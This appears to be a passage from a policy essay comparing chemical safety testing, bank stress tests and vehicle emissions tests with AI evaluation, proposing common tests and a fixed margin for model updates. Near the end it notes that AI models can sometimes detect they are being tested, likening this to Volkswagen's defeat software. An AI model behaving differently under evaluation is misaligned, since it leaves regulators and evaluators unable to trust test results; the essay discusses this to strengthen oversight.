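In 1981, OECD members agreed on mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to OECD guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, authorities in other member countries must accept the data for their own assessments. Those authorities can still reach different conclusions about whether to allow the chemical. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the arrangement saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year, mostly by avoiding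 repeated tests, which also spares animals.

Critics object that a laboratory can follow every rule and still miss the harm. The best-known dispute concerns bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can imitate the hormone oestrogen. In 2009, a large group of scientists led by John Peterson Myers complained that regulators were relying on a few industry-funded studies because those studies met Good Laboratory Practice standards. They said regulators were setting aside many academic studies that had found effects at low doses. One of the favoured studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, so it was poorly suited to detecting the effects of a chemical that imitates the hormone.

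Defenders of the guideline studies replied that academic experiments often used few animals and unvalidated methods. The dispute continues. In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake of bisphenol A that it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, because of an effect on immune cells in mice that the older standard tests didn't measure. Germany's institute for risk assessment disagreed and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the authority's. The critics were right that standard tests detect only the effects they are designed to measure, though they may be wrong about how dangerous bisphenol A is.

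Inspections under Good Laboratory Practice can catch invented results but not badly chosen tests, such as a study that uses an unsuitable type of rat. The planned Illinois audits of AI developers have the same limit. Mutual acceptance of test results would suit AI too, because the same few models are sold in the EU, California and New York. But if a test were insensitive, every regulator that accepted its results would make the same mistake.

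Chemical testing meets most of the four conditions. A substance doesn't change, regulators have seen thousands of them, and many countries require companies to supply data before they can sell certain products. It does least well on outcomes, because a slow effect on human health is hard to trace to one chemical, so regulators use animal tests as a substitute. AI evaluators use quizzes and simulated laboratories for the same reason, but they have far less experience of how well these substitutes work.

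### Bank stress tests

By early 2009, investors no longer believed what American banks said about their losses. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors gave the 19 largest banks the same hypothetical recession and asked how much each would lose over two years. The banks made the first estimates, and the supervisors challenged and adjusted them, partly by comparing the banks with one another. In May, the supervisors projected total losses of about $600 billion and told ten banks to add a combined $75 billion of capital.

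The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. This made it safe to publish poor results, because a bank that did badly would be recapitalized rather than collapse. The scenario wasn't especially harsh. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% for 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%.

Congress made bank stress tests annual in 2010, and the Federal Reserve then built its own models so that two banks with identical loans would get identical results. This removed the problem supervisors had with banks' internal models, which could give different results for the same loans.

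Researchers have used share prices to judge whether bank stress tests gave investors new information. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that investors had already worked out which banks would need capital in 2009, but not how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected fell when the results came out. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner also studied later rounds and found unusually large price movements and trading volumes after the results, especially for riskier banks.

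The results of bank stress tests seem to have become more predictable with repetition. Glasserman and Tangirala, of Columbia University, found in 2015 that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. Stable results are welcome if the risks are stable, but a bank that can predict its result can also move towards assets whose risks the test understates. The supervisor will then learn less each year about the growing risks.

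Secrecy about the Federal Reserve's stress-test models makes it harder for banks to copy them. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, warned in 2013 that banks might copy the models if they knew them, and so miss the same risks. But banks complained that the secrecy kept them from planning for the tests, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them.

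A common scenario can also test for the wrong crisis. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. It was not due to take the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because interest rates fell in the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023.

A dangerous-capability evaluation assumes an attacker, much as a bank stress test assumes a recession. A public body could specify a novice with a fixed budget and several weeks, then test every developer's model against that description. It would learn which model helps this novice most but could still miss the danger from a skilled group. Changing the attacker each year would help if a few tasks stayed the same so that results could be compared across years.

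The small number of AI developers doesn't rule out a common stress test, since the first one for banks covered only 19 of them. But those banks had millions of loans, and supervisors could demand the details of individual loans and study how similar ones had performed in earlier recessions. Officials who evaluate AI models have no comparable history of attacks to study, and most can't demand a version of the model without safeguards.

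### Vehicle emissions

Before a manufacturer can sell a car, it has to show that the car's exhaust emissions stay below legal limits. For decades, the test was done on rollers in a laboratory, with the car following a fixed pattern of speeds. Every car went through the same test, so the results were easy to compare.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed, how long the engine had run and whether anyone turned the steering wheel. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road.

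In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure on-road emissions from diesel cars sold in the United States. It expected them to be cleaner than those sold in Europe. The engineers tested three cars with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

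After the measurements appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the cars again and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen didn't admit that it had used software to cheat emissions tests until September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

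Deliberate cheating explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. In 2014, the same research organisation reported that a group of modern diesels from several makers emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit in real driving. Manufacturers had designed pollution controls around a narrow and predictable test. The European Commission's own research centre had published road measurements well above the limits in 2011, so officials knew about the gap years before the scandal.

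The European Union added a road test in September 2017. A car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic, over a route and in weather that the manufacturer can't fully predict. The rules at first let new models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. From 2020 they allowed 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams. Since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Roadside measurements have found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the newer rules.

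AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, even when no engineer has programmed them to do so. Hiding or varying the test helps, as it did with cars, but the road measurements worked because engineers could get an ordinary car without Volkswagen's permission and measure the harm directly at its exhaust pipe.

Outsiders can test an AI model's safeguards much as they would road-test a car, by sending dangerous requests to the public version. SecureBio does this repeatedly. They can't test the model's full ability this way, because the safeguards interfere. For cyberattacks, records of real misuse could serve as a real-world test of that ability if developers and victims shared them. For biological weapons, there is no safe way to measure it in the real world.

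### The four conditions in AI testing

| System | Stable object? | Many cases? | Observable outcomes? | Power to demand data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though rare harms take longer | Yes, before approval |
| Chemical safety tests | Yes | Yes | In animals, less often in people | Yes |
| Bank stress tests | Roughly, between annual tests | Few banks but millions of loans | Yes, in recessions | Yes |
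| Vehicle emissions tests | Yes, apart from software updates | Yes | Yes, at the exhaust pipe | Yes, and anyone can buy a car |
| AI and cyberattacks | No | Few models but many tasks | Partly, through real incidents | Strongest in the EU, weak in the American states |
| AI and biological weapons | No | Few models and perhaps a dozen controlled studies | Only for intermediate steps | Strongest in the EU, weak in the American states |

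Legislators could meet the last condition by passing a law. They can do little about the lack of observable outcomes in biology, where enough attacks to study would be a disaster. More uplift trials would provide both intermediate outcomes and more cases.

Changes in the object being tested are a more manageable problem, and drug regulators have a way of dealing with them. A company that makes a generic medicine can skip repeating the original trials if it shows that people absorb the generic about as well as the original. American regulators normally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%.

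An AI regulator could set a similar margin. After each update, the developer would rerun a short, fixed set of tasks and safeguard prompts, and would repeat the full evaluation if a result fell outside the margin. The Anthropic model that answered 37% of SecureBio's harmless biology questions and then 57% a month later would have failed such a check, because the second figure is 154% of the first.
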